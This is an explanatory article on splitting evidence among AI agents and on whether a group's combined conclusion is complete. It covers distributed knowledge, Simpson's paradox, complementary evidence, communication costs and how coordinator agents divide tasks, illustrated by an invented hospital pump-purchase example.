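# Dividing evidence among AI agents, and whether the group's conclusion is complete

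## What it means to divide evidence and to reach a complete conclusion

Dividing evidence among AI agents means giving each agent only part of the material relevant to a question, then combining their findings into one answer. The central problem is whether a competent reader of all the material would have given the same answer. Sometimes the answers differ because the only agent that read a fact that would have changed the answer did not share it, or because no agent read it.

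A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when other software lets it act. The model outputs a request for a web search, a file or a calculation, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops. The AI company Anthropic defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog.

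In a group of agents, one usually directs the rest. This *coordinator*, which developers often call the lead agent or the orchestrator, splits up the work and starts the other agents. Each of these agents sends back a *report* of what it found, and the coordinator writes the conclusion. According to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both now ship this arrangement with their models. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity programming tool, describes a variant that adds a message board shared by all the agents and a verifier that checks their work.

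Developers divide evidence among agents for several reasons. The material on a large question may exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Agents that work in parallel also finish sooner. Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives both reasons and adds a third, the need to work with many complicated tools. Dividing the evidence can greatly reduce how much the coordinator has to read. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice to developers, describes an agent that may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and send the coordinator a report of one or two thousand.

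Access rights can force designers to divide evidence in ways they would not choose for convenience. For example, one agent may be allowed to read a company's contracts and another its personnel files, with no agent allowed to read both. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) models such situations by treating every file, database or website as an "agent" that holds its own information and that others can read only if they gain access. Some designers also keep agents apart to get independent views, since an agent that has not seen another's conclusion cannot copy its mistakes.

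When Vals AI compared teams of agents with single agents on a programming benchmark, the teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant for only one of the two models, at one of two levels of reasoning effort. Anthropic warns against using multiple agents when they all need the same context or their tasks depend heavily on one another. This warning is relevant to dividing evidence because an agent that lacks the context may not recognise the significance of the evidence it has.

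### Holding the evidence and using it

An agent's *part* is the share of the evidence that it can read, and the *pooled evidence* is everything in at least one agent's part. The group's *coverage* is how much of the relevant evidence in the world is in the pool. Coverage is separate from correct use of the pooled evidence, since a group can have excellent coverage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, or reason correctly from a pool that lacks relevant evidence. A conclusion is *complete* if taking all the relevant evidence into account would not change it. A group may reach a complete conclusion by luck, but to do so reliably it needs both coverage and correct use.

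In an invented example, a hospital asks a coordinator whether to buy infusion pumps from a certain manufacturer, and the coordinator starts three agents. One reads the company's accounts, one reads its safety certificates, and one reads press coverage and court records. The accounts contain a deeply buried note that the company moved pump production from Lyon to a new plant in Gdańsk last spring. The pumps' safety certificate is valid for two more years but covers only pumps made in Lyon. The press coverage and court records contain nothing worrying. Neither the note nor the certificate is alarming by itself, but anyone who reads both will advise the hospital to wait, because the pumps it would receive have no certificate.

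The note and the certificate are *private evidence* because only one agent holds each. If the coordinator had also given all three agents the manufacturer's flattering brochure, the brochure would be *shared evidence*. The case would then be what psychologists call a *hidden profile*, a task in which the shared evidence favours a wrong answer but the combined private evidence shows the right one.

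The group can miss the decisive fact at four points. First, the fact may not be in any agent's part of the evidence. Suppose the accounts contain no such note, and the only trace of the move is a building permit in Gdańsk's city archive, where nobody thought to look. Even if all three agents work flawlessly, the coordinator will still recommend the pumps. Discussion among the agents will not help, since none of them has the fact.

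Even if the note is in the accounts, the agent might read it and not report it. The agent was told to judge whether the company is solvent, and a change of plant has little to do with solvency, so it is right, under its instructions, to leave the note out. The note is important because of the wording of a certificate that this agent has never seen.

A report can also distort the evidence it mentions. The accounts agent may pass on the news about Gdańsk while the certificates agent shortens "valid for pumps manufactured at the Lyon plant" to "the pumps hold a valid safety certificate". The coordinator has no reason to doubt that sentence. Summaries often omit such qualifications, usually without harm. *Reporting loss* is the predictive information lost when agents send summaries or probabilities instead of the evidence.

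Finally, the coordinator may receive both facts intact, one near the top of the first report and the other near the bottom of the second, but fail to connect them. It might then recommend the purchase because it finds no serious objection in any of the three reports.

The hospital gets the same bad advice each time, possibly in the same words, so it cannot tell from the advice which failure produced it. The failures need very different remedies. If the permit was never found, the agents need to search more widely, and if the note was found but not reported, they need better instructions. If the certificate was shortened, they need to send the document itself. If the facts were reported but not connected, the coordinator needs to read the reports it already has more carefully.

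The natural standard for telling these failures apart is a *full-information reader*, a single competent agent that receives all the pooled evidence. Where the note was in the accounts, this reader would have advised the hospital to wait, so the group misused evidence it had. Where the only trace was the permit in the archive, the reader would also have recommended the pumps, because the permit was not in the pooled evidence. Matching the full-information reader therefore shows that a group has used its evidence well, but not that the evidence covered everything relevant. An experiment that compares a group with a single model reading everything only approximates this standard, because a real model may overlook one note in a long set of accounts.

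An *omission* is relevant evidence that never affects the conclusion. Some omissions are harmless. If the manufacturer were also bankrupt, the hospital would be right to refuse the pumps whether or not anyone had noticed the certificate.

### What a group knows without any member knowing it

Long before language models, logicians had a precise definition of what the members of a group know between them. In Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. For example, if one member knows A and another knows that A implies B, the group has distributed knowledge of B, even if neither member knows B. The hospital's agents are in this position. One knows that the pumps now come from Gdańsk and another knows that pumps from Gdańsk have no certificate,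 so the group has distributed knowledge that the pumps have no certificate.

Distributed knowledge is the weakest level of group knowledge. Above it come facts that some member knows, then facts that every member knows, and finally common knowledge, where everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses call the move from distributed to explicit knowledge "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock in a computer network, where processes wait for one another forever. The information that the system is deadlocked is spread across it, and a detection algorithm has to bring that information together in one place. In a group of agents with a coordinator, it is enough for the coordinator to learn the fact.

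The formal definition works with possible situations. Write $s \sim_a t$ if agent $a$, when the actual situation is $s$, cannot rule out $t$. The agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation that the agent cannot rule out. For a group $G$, take the situations that no member can rule out:

$$\sim_G \;=\; \bigcap_{a \in G} \sim_a$$

A statement is distributed knowledge in a group $G$ if it is true in every possibility that no member of $G$ can rule out. *Comparing Knowledge* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) illustrates this with a closed box that contains a penny and a quarter. Alice learns which side of the penny faces up, Bob learns the same about the quarter, and Charles learns only whether the two coins match. None of them alone knows how both coins lie, but any two of them know it together, because each rules out two of the four possibilities and only one is consistent with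 what both have learned.

A group can have distributed knowledge of something its members could not find out by talking. *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995) shows this with a case in which a group has distributed knowledge of a plain fact that does not follow from all the statements its members know, so no dialogue between them will produce it. *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge* (Roelofsen and Wang, 2005) gives a smaller example with four situations, which the coins illustrate.

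In a variant of the Alice and Bob example, both coins lie heads up, but the language lacks the words "heads" and "tails", so they can talk only about whether the coins match and who knows what. Alice cannot rule out heads-heads or heads-tails, and Bob cannot rule out heads-heads or tails-heads. Only heads-heads is on both lists, so by the definition they have distributed knowledge that the coins match. But Alice can tell Bob only that she does not know whether the coins match, that he does not know either, and that each of them is aware of this. Bob already knew all of that, because it would be true however the coins lay. Alice likewise already knew everything Bob can say. Although their combined information shows that the coins match, they cannot use this language to share it.

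Van der Hoek and colleagues proved that this problem disappears if there are finitely many situations and the language can distinguish any two of them with a sentence true in one and false in the other. When those conditions don't hold, logicians use two different definitions. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) calls them the "intersection" approach, which is the formula above, and the "full communication" approach, which counts only what follows from statements that members know and can express. Whatever is distributed knowledge under full communication is also distributed knowledge under intersection, but not the other way round. Under the intersection approach, members can share information by any means. They might point at the situations they have excluded, or "somehow merge their databases or neural networks".

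Language-model agents that write free prose have words for heads, tails and Gdańsk, so they will seldom lack the vocabulary to report what they know. But a coordinator can recreate the problem by asking for reports on a fixed form. An agent cannot mention Lyon in a field that reads "valid certificate: yes or no". One way round this is for the agent to hand over the file. Baltag and Smets formalise this step in their earlier paper, where one agent gives another access to its whole database instead of choosing sentences from it. They argue that expressing everything an agent knows may take an enormous sentence, or may be impossible in any sentence. They also argue that when agents make announcements one after another, an early announcement can leave a later speaker unable to express something that was expressible before.

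Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, give a further reason not to equate distributed knowledge with the outcome of a discussion, a reading they call a misconception. A group can have distributed knowledge of the statement "the pumps come from Gdańsk and the certificates agent does not know it" (their own version uses a bare letter for the fact). But the certificates agent can never come to know this statement, because once it learns that the pumps come from Gdańsk, the second half becomes false. Distributed knowledge describes the situation before anyone spoke. Ågotnes and Wáng suggest that one can read it instead as the knowledge of a third party, outside the group, who has access to everything the members know. That outsider is very nearly the full-information reader, except that the logician's outsider draws every consequence of what it knows.

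### The requirement of total evidence

Distributed knowledge concerns what follows with certainty from the pooled evidence. Most evidence only makes a conclusion more or less probable, so one more fact can reverse the conclusion. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) gives the example of a patient with a streptococcus infection who has received penicillin. Almost all such infections clear up quickly, so this one almost certainly will. But the patient also belongs to other classes of case, and for some of these, equally true premises make a quick recovery extremely unlikely. To decide which premises to rely on, Hempel uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *requirement of total evidence*, under which "the total evidence available must be taken as basis" for judging how well a hypothesis is supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf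 Carnap* refers to evidence available to the scientist "or her scientific community", and for a group of agents the counterpart is the pooled evidence. The requirement therefore applies to the use of evidence and not to its coverage, since it does not require anyone to look for more.

Valid deductions meet the requirement automatically, as Hempel points out, because no additional premise can undo them. An agent that has strictly proved something from its own part, if what it read there is true, need not ask what the others hold. For everything else Carnap allows one exemption. A reasoner may work from a smaller body of evidence $e_1$ if the remainder $e_2$ makes no difference to the hypothesis $h$, which in terms of the degree of confirmation $c$ means

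$$c(h,\, e_1 \cdot e_2) = c(h,\, e_1).$$

An investigator who has both bodies of evidence can check whether this holds. The certificates agent has only $e_1$, so it cannot work out whether the accounts affect its verdict on the pumps.

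## Which questions can be answered from separate parts

Whether an agent can answer a question without seeing the other parts depends on the question as well as the evidence. The certificates agent can count the company's certificates without seeing the accounts, but it can't determine whether they cover the pumps now on sale. A coordinator can often tell which kind of question it has before it divides the evidence.

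### Quantities that combine exactly

Suppose the coordinator wants to know how many complaints hospitals have filed about the pumps, and gives each of ten agents a tenth of the files. Each agent counts the complaints in its part and the coordinator adds up the ten numbers. The total is exactly what a full-information reader would have counted, however the coordinator dealt out the files. Maxima work just as well, since the largest repair bill in all the files is the largest of the ten agents' largest bills. In general, a quantity $f$ combines exactly if there is an operation $\oplus$ such that

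$$f(P \cup Q) = f(P) \oplus f(Q)$$

for any two parts $P$ and $Q$ with no items in common. For counts and sums the operation is addition, and for maxima it is taking the larger number. Overlapping parts spoil a count but not a maximum. If two agents hold copies of the same complaint, the total includes it twice, so the agents should also send reference numbers that let the coordinator remove duplicates.

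The coordinator can work out an exact overall average if each agent reports how many items it read as well as their average. The counts are needed because the same averages can give different results. If one agent reports an average repair bill of €100 and another reports €200, the overall average is €110 when the first agent read nine bills and the second read one, but €190 when the first read one and the second read nine.

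The overall median, the middle value when all the numbers are in order, can't always be worked out from each agent's median, even if the agents also report how many numbers they hold. Suppose three agents hold three numbers each and report medians of 2, 5 and 8. If their numbers are (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the overall median is 5. If they are (2, 2, 9), (5, 5, 9) and (8, 8, 9), the overall median is 8, although the agents' reports are the same. The coordinator can still find the median without collecting all the numbers if it may ask more than once. It asks each agent how many of its numbers are at most 500, then adds the answers to learn on which side of 500 the median lies. Each further question halves the range, so ten rounds are enough for whole numbers from 1 to 1,000.

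The group can also miss the most common item if each agent reports only the most common one in its part. Suppose one agent finds five complaints about leaks and four about alarms, and another finds five about batteries and four about alarms. The coordinator hears only about leaks and batteries, even though alarms have the most complaints overall, with eight.

A chain of facts is difficult for a different reason, which is that an agent may not know which of its facts are needed. To find the boss of George's friend, the coordinator needs one agent to report that George's friend is Mary and another to report that Mary's boss is Paula. The second agent may know the bosses of a thousand people, so it has no reason to report Paula until somebody tells it about Mary.

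### Claims that something is absent

A single agent can establish that some complaint mentions a fire, but the group can establish that none does only if every agent searches its whole part. Suppose an agent overlooks a fire complaint one time in twenty. If the files contain exactly one, the group will wrongly report that there are none 5% of the time, however many agents share the work. An error is more likely when the group has to list several fire complaints, because missing any one makes the list incomplete. If each of ten parts contains one fire complaint and the agents err independently, the chance that the list has all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

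"Found nothing" is also an ambiguous report, because the agent may have read all its files, stopped after forty pages, or failed to open half of them. The report is useful only if the agent lists what it searched. Even then, ten thorough searches show only that the pooled evidence contains no fire complaint, since a hospital may have filed one elsewhere.

### When the parts and the total disagree

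A coordinator can add up its agents' counts correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The best-known example comes from Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, a study of kidney-stone patients. Two of its groups had 350 patients each. One group had open surgery (treatment A), and the other had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small incision. A treatment succeeded if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, sets out the results by stone size:

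| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

If one agent reads the small-stone cases and another reads the large-stone cases, both will prefer A, but a coordinator that adds up their figures will prefer B. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

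The reversal occurs because the two treatments had different mixes of patients. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of A's patients had them, compared with 23% of B's. Each treatment's overall success rate is an average of its rates for large and small stones, weighted by the share of its patients in each group, so A's overall rate is closer to its large-stone rate and B's is closer to its small-stone rate.

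Here the verdict from the divided data is the right one. Bottou explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications unless a patient had very large stones, so B had the easier cases. A fair comparison gives both treatments the same mix of small and large stones. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large. With those weights, A succeeds in about 83% of cases ($0.51 \times 0.931 + 0.49 \times 0.730$) and B in about 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals. *Causal Confirmation Measures* reweights the same data the same way and also finds A better overall.

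The general formula for this adjustment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives it, is

$$p(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_Z p(Y \mid X, Z)\, p(Z).$$

Here $X$ is the treatment, $Y$ is the outcome and $Z$ is the variable that defines the groups. The expression $do(X)$ means that someone sets the treatment rather than observing who received it.

The correct conclusion from the same numbers would be reversed if the causal story were different. In *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) contrasts a variable such as gender, which treatment cannot change, with blood pressure, which it can. Suppose the figures in the table stay the same, but the two rows represent patients whose blood pressure was low or high *after* treatment, and treatment was assigned at random. Then 270 of B's patients have low blood pressure, compared with only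 87 of A's, and patients with low blood pressure recover more often. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure leaves out the main way in which B helps. The totals now give the correct answer, and two agents with one row each would both recommend A, the worse treatment.

The encyclopedia entry has a medical example with the same structure. Birth control pills promote thrombosis (blood clotting) through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Analyzing pregnant and non-pregnant women separately would not give the pill's net effect, because it would leave out the effect the pill has by preventing pregnancy.

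No one can tell from this kind of data, however much there is, whether the third variable influences the treatment or the treatment influences the third variable, because any figures that could arise in one case could also arise in the other. A coordinator with all 700 patient records would therefore still need to know how the doctors chose the treatment, and that information might be in a hospital guideline that none of the agents received.

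Under Pearl's *back-door criterion*, the separate groups give the right answer when the grouping variable is not an effect of the treatment and blocks every path in the causal diagram that ends with an arrow into the treatment. Stone size meets both conditions if it is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. But Bottou points out that the availability of an experienced surgeon could also have affected both, and that nobody can tell from these data whether taking it into account would reverse the conclusion again. If it did affect both, the separate groups and the total could both give wrong answers.

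Dividing by a variable that was settled before treatment can also be misleading. Pearl gives a case in which the grouping variable has two hidden causes, one of which also affects the treatment and the other the outcome. Dividing by that variable creates a misleading association between treatment and outcome. Similarly, if you know that at least one of two independently tossed coins shows tails, then learning that one shows heads means the other must show tails.

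Two simple checks can rule out a reversal. If both treatments have the same share of large-stone patients, a treatment that does better in every group must also do better overall, which is one reason researchers assign treatments at random. A reversal is also impossible if one treatment's worst group rate is higher than the other's best. The kidney-stone figures fail both checks, because the treatments have different shares of large-stone patients and their group rates overlap (73% to 93% for A, 69% to 87% for B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables show a reversal in simulations. A reversal is therefore unlikely in a single arbitrary table, but researchers can group real data in many ways, which creates more chances for one to appear.

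In a case of Simpson's paradox, the way the evidence is divided determines whether the agents see the overall comparison or the comparisons within groups. Early Covid-19 data showed a higher death rate among recorded cases in Italy than in China, but a higher rate in China within every age group. If one agent per country reported a single rate, the coordinator could not detect the reversal. If the agents reported deaths and cases for each age group, the coordinator could compare the countries both overall and by age.

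### Complements and substitutes

The note about Gdańsk and the certificate for pumps made in Lyon are worth far more together than apart, which makes them *complements*. Pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is worth less once the other is known. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates both with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because either one gives much of what the other would add. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture begins to condense) are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is much more likely when they are close together.

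Chen and Waggoner measure the value of evidence by how much it improves a decision. If $S$ is some evidence, $d$ a possible decision, $e$ the true state of affairs and $u$ the resulting benefit, then the value of deciding after seeing $S$ is

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_d \; \mathbb{E}[u(d,e) \mid S]\Big].$$

For two pieces of evidence $A$ and $B$, the simplest version of their definition compares what $A$ adds when $B$ is already known with what it adds to no evidence at all. They are substitutes if

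$$V(A,B) - V(B) \;\le\; V(A) - V(\varnothing),$$

and complements if the inequality points the other way.

In the closed-box example, Alice has seen the penny and Bob the quarter, both fairly tossed, and someone offers €1 for saying correctly whether the coins match. A blind guess wins 50 cents on average. So does a guess based on one coin, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. Someone who knows both coins wins the full euro. Each observation therefore adds nothing alone and 50 cents when the other is available, so the two are complements. If the prize is instead for saying correctly how *either* coin landed, one observation is enough to win and the second adds nothing, so the same observations are substitutes.

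Whether two documents belong in the same part depends on what the coordinator wants to decide. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which two signals must be substitutes, or complements, in every decision problem. Chen and Waggoner looked for non-trivial evidence that would count as substitutes in every problem, and their results were largely negative. A coordinator therefore can't label two documents as substitutes once and rely on the label for every later question.

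Dividing substitutes is fairly safe, since the group loses little if one agent leaves its piece out. Complements are dangerous to divide because each agent may correctly judge that its piece alone changes nothing, and leave it out. The coordinator should put complements in the same part where possible, or ask for both pieces in full.

Finding the complements can be very hard. Chen and Waggoner study a decision-maker who can obtain only some of the available evidence and can ask how valuable any selection would be. If the pieces of evidence are substitutes, fast methods can find a selection with at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best selection's value. If they are complements, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value without asking exponentially many such questions. This is a worst-case result, and real files usually have titles and dates that help, but it explains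 why trying documents one at a time is a poor way to discover that two of them matter together.

### How much the agents must exchange

*Communication complexity* is the study of how much separate parties must exchange to compute an answer that depends on what all of them hold. Andrew Yao founded the subject in 1979. In its simplest form, Alice and Bob each hold a string of $n$ bits (zeros and ones), and we count the bits they send in the worst case. Bob can always send his whole string, so the interesting question is when they can send fewer bits.

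Alice can learn whether their strings contain an even number of ones in total if Bob sends her just one bit, indicating whether his own number is even. They can check whether two long files are identical by comparing short random fingerprints, with a tiny chance of error. But suppose each has a list of suppliers, drawn from $n$ possible companies. To find out whether any company is on both lists, they must in the worst case exchange a number of bits proportional to $n$, even if they accept a small chance of error or are told to keep their reports short.

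These results place no limit on what Alice and Bob can each compute on their own. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, add the limits of transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. In their framework, $w$ agents each receive an equal share of an input of length $N$ and send one another single tokens, and one agent acts as manager. The transformer is idealised so that each attention head (the component that looks up earlier text) picks out a single position. The researchers calculate the number of messages, the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another (a rough measure of waiting time), and the total computation.

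| Task | Messages | Steps in sequence | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value stored under a given key | $\Theta(1)$ | $\Theta(1)$ | $\Theta(w)$ |
| State tracking: apply a long series of changes | $\Theta(w)$ | $O(N/w + \log w)$ | $\Theta(N)$ |
| Multi-step reasoning: follow a chain of $k$ facts | $\Theta(k)$ | $O(k)$ | $O(wk)$ |

$O(k)$ means that some method needs at most an amount proportional to $k$. $\Theta(k)$ also means that no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

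Recall divides well because each agent can look for the key in its own part, and the one that finds it sends the value to the manager. The number of messages is constant only if we count just the successful agent's message. In the fuller version of the proof, the other agents return a "null" token to show that they did not find the key, and if those tokens count as messages, the total grows with the number of agents. When the question is whether something is absent, the answer consists entirely of these null reports, so the manager can't do without them.

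State tracking covers tasks such as following the moves in a chess game or the changes a program makes to a list. Each agent combines the changes in its own stretch into one overall change. Neighbouring agents then merge their results in pairs, and this repeats until one result remains. Because the order of the changes can matter, each stretch must be unbroken and only neighbours may merge. More agents can shorten the wait considerably, but every agent has to send something because any stretch can alter the final result.

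When a question depends on a chain of $k$ facts, such as who owns the company that owns the supplier, the manager asks all the agents for the first fact, uses the answer in the next question, and continues for $k$ rounds. Adding agents lets the group hold more facts but doesn't shorten the chain in the worst case, when successive facts lie with different agents. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the number of messages must grow with $k$ even when there are only two agents. One round of short reports is therefore the wrong design for these questions.

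They also prove that a single agent whose context window fits the input can reproduce any of these group procedures with the same total computation, up to a constant factor. Dividing the work can save time or make room for more evidence, but it can't reduce the total work by more than that factor. It also can't save time without extra messages. If the number of messages needed stays fixed however many agents share the input, one agent could have answered in a fixed number of steps.

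Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods on two of Meta's Llama models from 2024, with the order of messages programmed in advance. For recall, they hid a fact in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Agents that each read one section found it every time in 119 of the 121 combinations of document length and the fact's position, and their lowest score was 70%. A majority vote among eight agents that each read the whole document failed every time in five of the combinations. For deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, merging in pairs beat both voting and having every agent report directly to one manager, especially for long strings. For chains of facts, repeated questioning generally beat voting, and its advantage grew with the number of links and facts. With only four links, voting sometimes did better, perhaps because each round of questions was another chance to fail.

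Newer models would score differently. The agents also did not have to work out how to divide the question, because the methods were programmed. The bounds depend on the idealised transformer but not on the scores.

The even-or-odd task also shows how small errors build up when a group merges results repeatedly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues assume that each of $M$ merging steps goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Two errors cancel out, so the final answer is wrong exactly when the number of errors is odd, which has probability

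$$\frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^M}{2}.$$

Finding the parity of 64 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) by merging results in pairs takes 63 steps. If each step has a 1% error rate, the final answer is wrong about 36% of the time. Merging eight results at a time takes nine steps and cuts this to about 8%, if the larger merges are no less reliable. Errors affect a maximum less, because misreading a small number as another small number usually doesn't change the answer. A question that divides perfectly in theory may therefore still be a poor choice for agents that make occasional mistakes.

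### Testing a question before dividing it

The example with the medians suggests a general test. Before starting the agents, the coordinator writes down exactly what each will report. It then tries to invent two bodies of evidence that would produce the same reports but have different correct answers. If it finds such a pair, the reports are not enough. In symbols, let $x_i$ be agent $i$'s part, $r_i(x_i)$ its report and $f(x)$ the correct answer from all the parts. The reports are sufficient only if, for any two possible bodies of evidence $x$ and $y$,

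$$r_i(x_i) = r_i(y_i) \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x) = f(y).$$

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two makers' pumps is more reliable, and five agents each read the maintenance log of one of its five wards. The coordinator plans to ask each agent which maker did better, but it can easily construct different logs that would produce the same five answers. Maker X's pumps could be slightly more reliable in three wards and much less reliable in the other two, or much more reliable in those three and slightly less reliable in the other two. The more reliable maker overall might differ between these cases, so the coordinator instead asks for the number of pumps and the number of failures for each maker.

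Those counts give the correct totals, but the hospital may have sent most of maker Y's pumps to intensive care, where every pump wears out faster. The coordinator therefore keeps each ward's counts separate and asks how the hospital decided which pumps went where. It also adds a field for the dates each agent read, because an agent that read half a log could otherwise return the same report as one that read a complete log with fewer failures. If the right answer to one agent's question depends on another agent's reply, as with a chain of owners, the coordinator plans a second round.

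The test works best when the question has a definite form. Whether the hospital should buy the pumps could depend on almost anything in the files, and a coordinator that has never heard of the Gdańsk plant is unlikely to think of the case that would show that its report form is inadequate. It is safer to give one agent all the files for such an open question, if they fit in its context window. If they don't, the agents should send the coordinator the original wording of anything that could limit or change the meaning of another document, even if it seems irrelevant to their own task.

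## Splitting a question into subtasks

A coordinator usually has to divide a question before anyone has read the evidence. If a hospital asks whether to buy certain infusion pumps, the coordinator has to choose subjects such as accounts, certificates and court records itself, because they aren't in the question. Its agents will mostly search where it sends them.

### How a coordinator divides the work

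Anthropic's Research system, which the company described in June 2025, answers questions by searching the web and the user's files. According to Anthropic's post, which Willison quotes, a lead agent coordinates the work. It starts by planning its approach and saves the plan outside its context window. It could otherwise lose the plan, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens.

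The lead agent then starts three to five *subagents* at once. It tells each one what to find out, how to format its report, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. Each subagent has its own context window. After each search, it considers what it has learned and what is still missing before choosing the next one, and it continues until it can send the lead agent a condensed report. The lead agent writes the answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* also lists a separate agent for citations.

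One of Anthropic's examples is a request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group split the list among subagents and found the correct answers, while a single agent searched slowly through one company after another and failed. This question is extremely easy to divide because each company's board can be looked up separately and the coordinator only has to combine the lists.

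On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a group with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so the score could have risen from 10 points to 19 or from 40 to 76. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that a group therefore uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Much of the group's gain may therefore come from reading more, regardless of how many agents do it. Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not have made good use of that many tokens in one context, so the extra reading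 was possible only because the work was divided.

Early versions of the system divided questions badly. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The lead agent's instructions were also sometimes too short. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* retells a case in which it told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others did the same work on current supply chains. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* also links vague task descriptions to duplicated work and gaps. Duplication can leave gaps because an agent repeating another's search is not searching elsewhere.

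Agents built on the same model are especially likely to interpret a vague instruction in the same way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them chose the same name for their working copy of the code. In another trial, agents could talk to one another and were free to build anything impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program.

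### How the division creates omissions

Agents can all search the wrong place even when their instructions are precise. In August 2026, Anthropic reported testing two ways of searching software for security flaws. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code. In the other, 45 agents received identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects and could use a shared forum to coordinate and review one another's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid.

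With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while the 45 coordinating agents found 266 using 27 million. About half of those 266 were outside the directories that the independent agents were assigned to search, and inside those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the coordinating group's advantage thus came from searching places that the fixed assignments left out. But the coordinating group found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws and missed the other 9.

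The same kind of omission arises for the hospital when the subquestions don't cover the whole question. Suppose the coordinator asks whether the manufacturer is solvent, whether its certificates are valid and whether anyone has sued it. All three answers could be reassuring, and the pumps could still be a bad purchase because they don't fit the hospital's tubing. Before starting any agents, the coordinator can look for such gaps by assuming that every subquestion gets a perfect answer and asking what could still go wrong.

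*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 requests for large tables of facts from the web. One request asks for the minimum grades required by civil engineering master's programmes at the Ivy League universities in the US and the Group of Eight universities in Australia. Wong and colleagues examined the failures and found that agents often had not broken a complex request into all the searches it needed. If a coordinator leaves one university off its list, its subagents can complete every task they receive and the table will still be missing that university.

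Other evidence is missed because it is split between two subtasks, even when each subtask is sensible. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example from debugging. A common way to find which of many files makes a program fail is to test half of them, keep the half that fails and repeat. This doesn't work if the failure requires two particular files and they land in different halves, because neither half fails alone. The slides add a test of every pair of files. A computer may be able to test all 4,950 pairs of 100 files automatically, but that many pairs of long documents would be a lot for agents to read.

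Using more agents makes it likelier that two related documents end up apart. If a coordinator deals $n$ documents at random into $k$ equal parts, the probability that two particular documents land in the same part is

$$\frac{n/k - 1}{n - 1},$$

which is slightly less than $1/k$. For 100 documents it is 19% with five agents and 9% with ten. If the answer depends on three documents, the chance that one of five agents receives all three is only 3.5%. Real coordinators do better than this because they divide by subject, which keeps most related documents together. The pairs that they separate tend to be those whose connection nobody expected, such as a note about a factory in the accounts and the wording of a safety certificate.

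When agents work in parallel, what one finds also can't change what another searches for. Suppose the accounts show that the manufacturer bought its pump business from another company two years ago, and most lawsuits over the pumps name the previous owner. The agent searching the court records started at the same time as the agent reading the accounts, so it searches only for the manufacturer's name and misses those lawsuits. A single agent could have read the accounts first, learned the previous owner's name and searched for that too.

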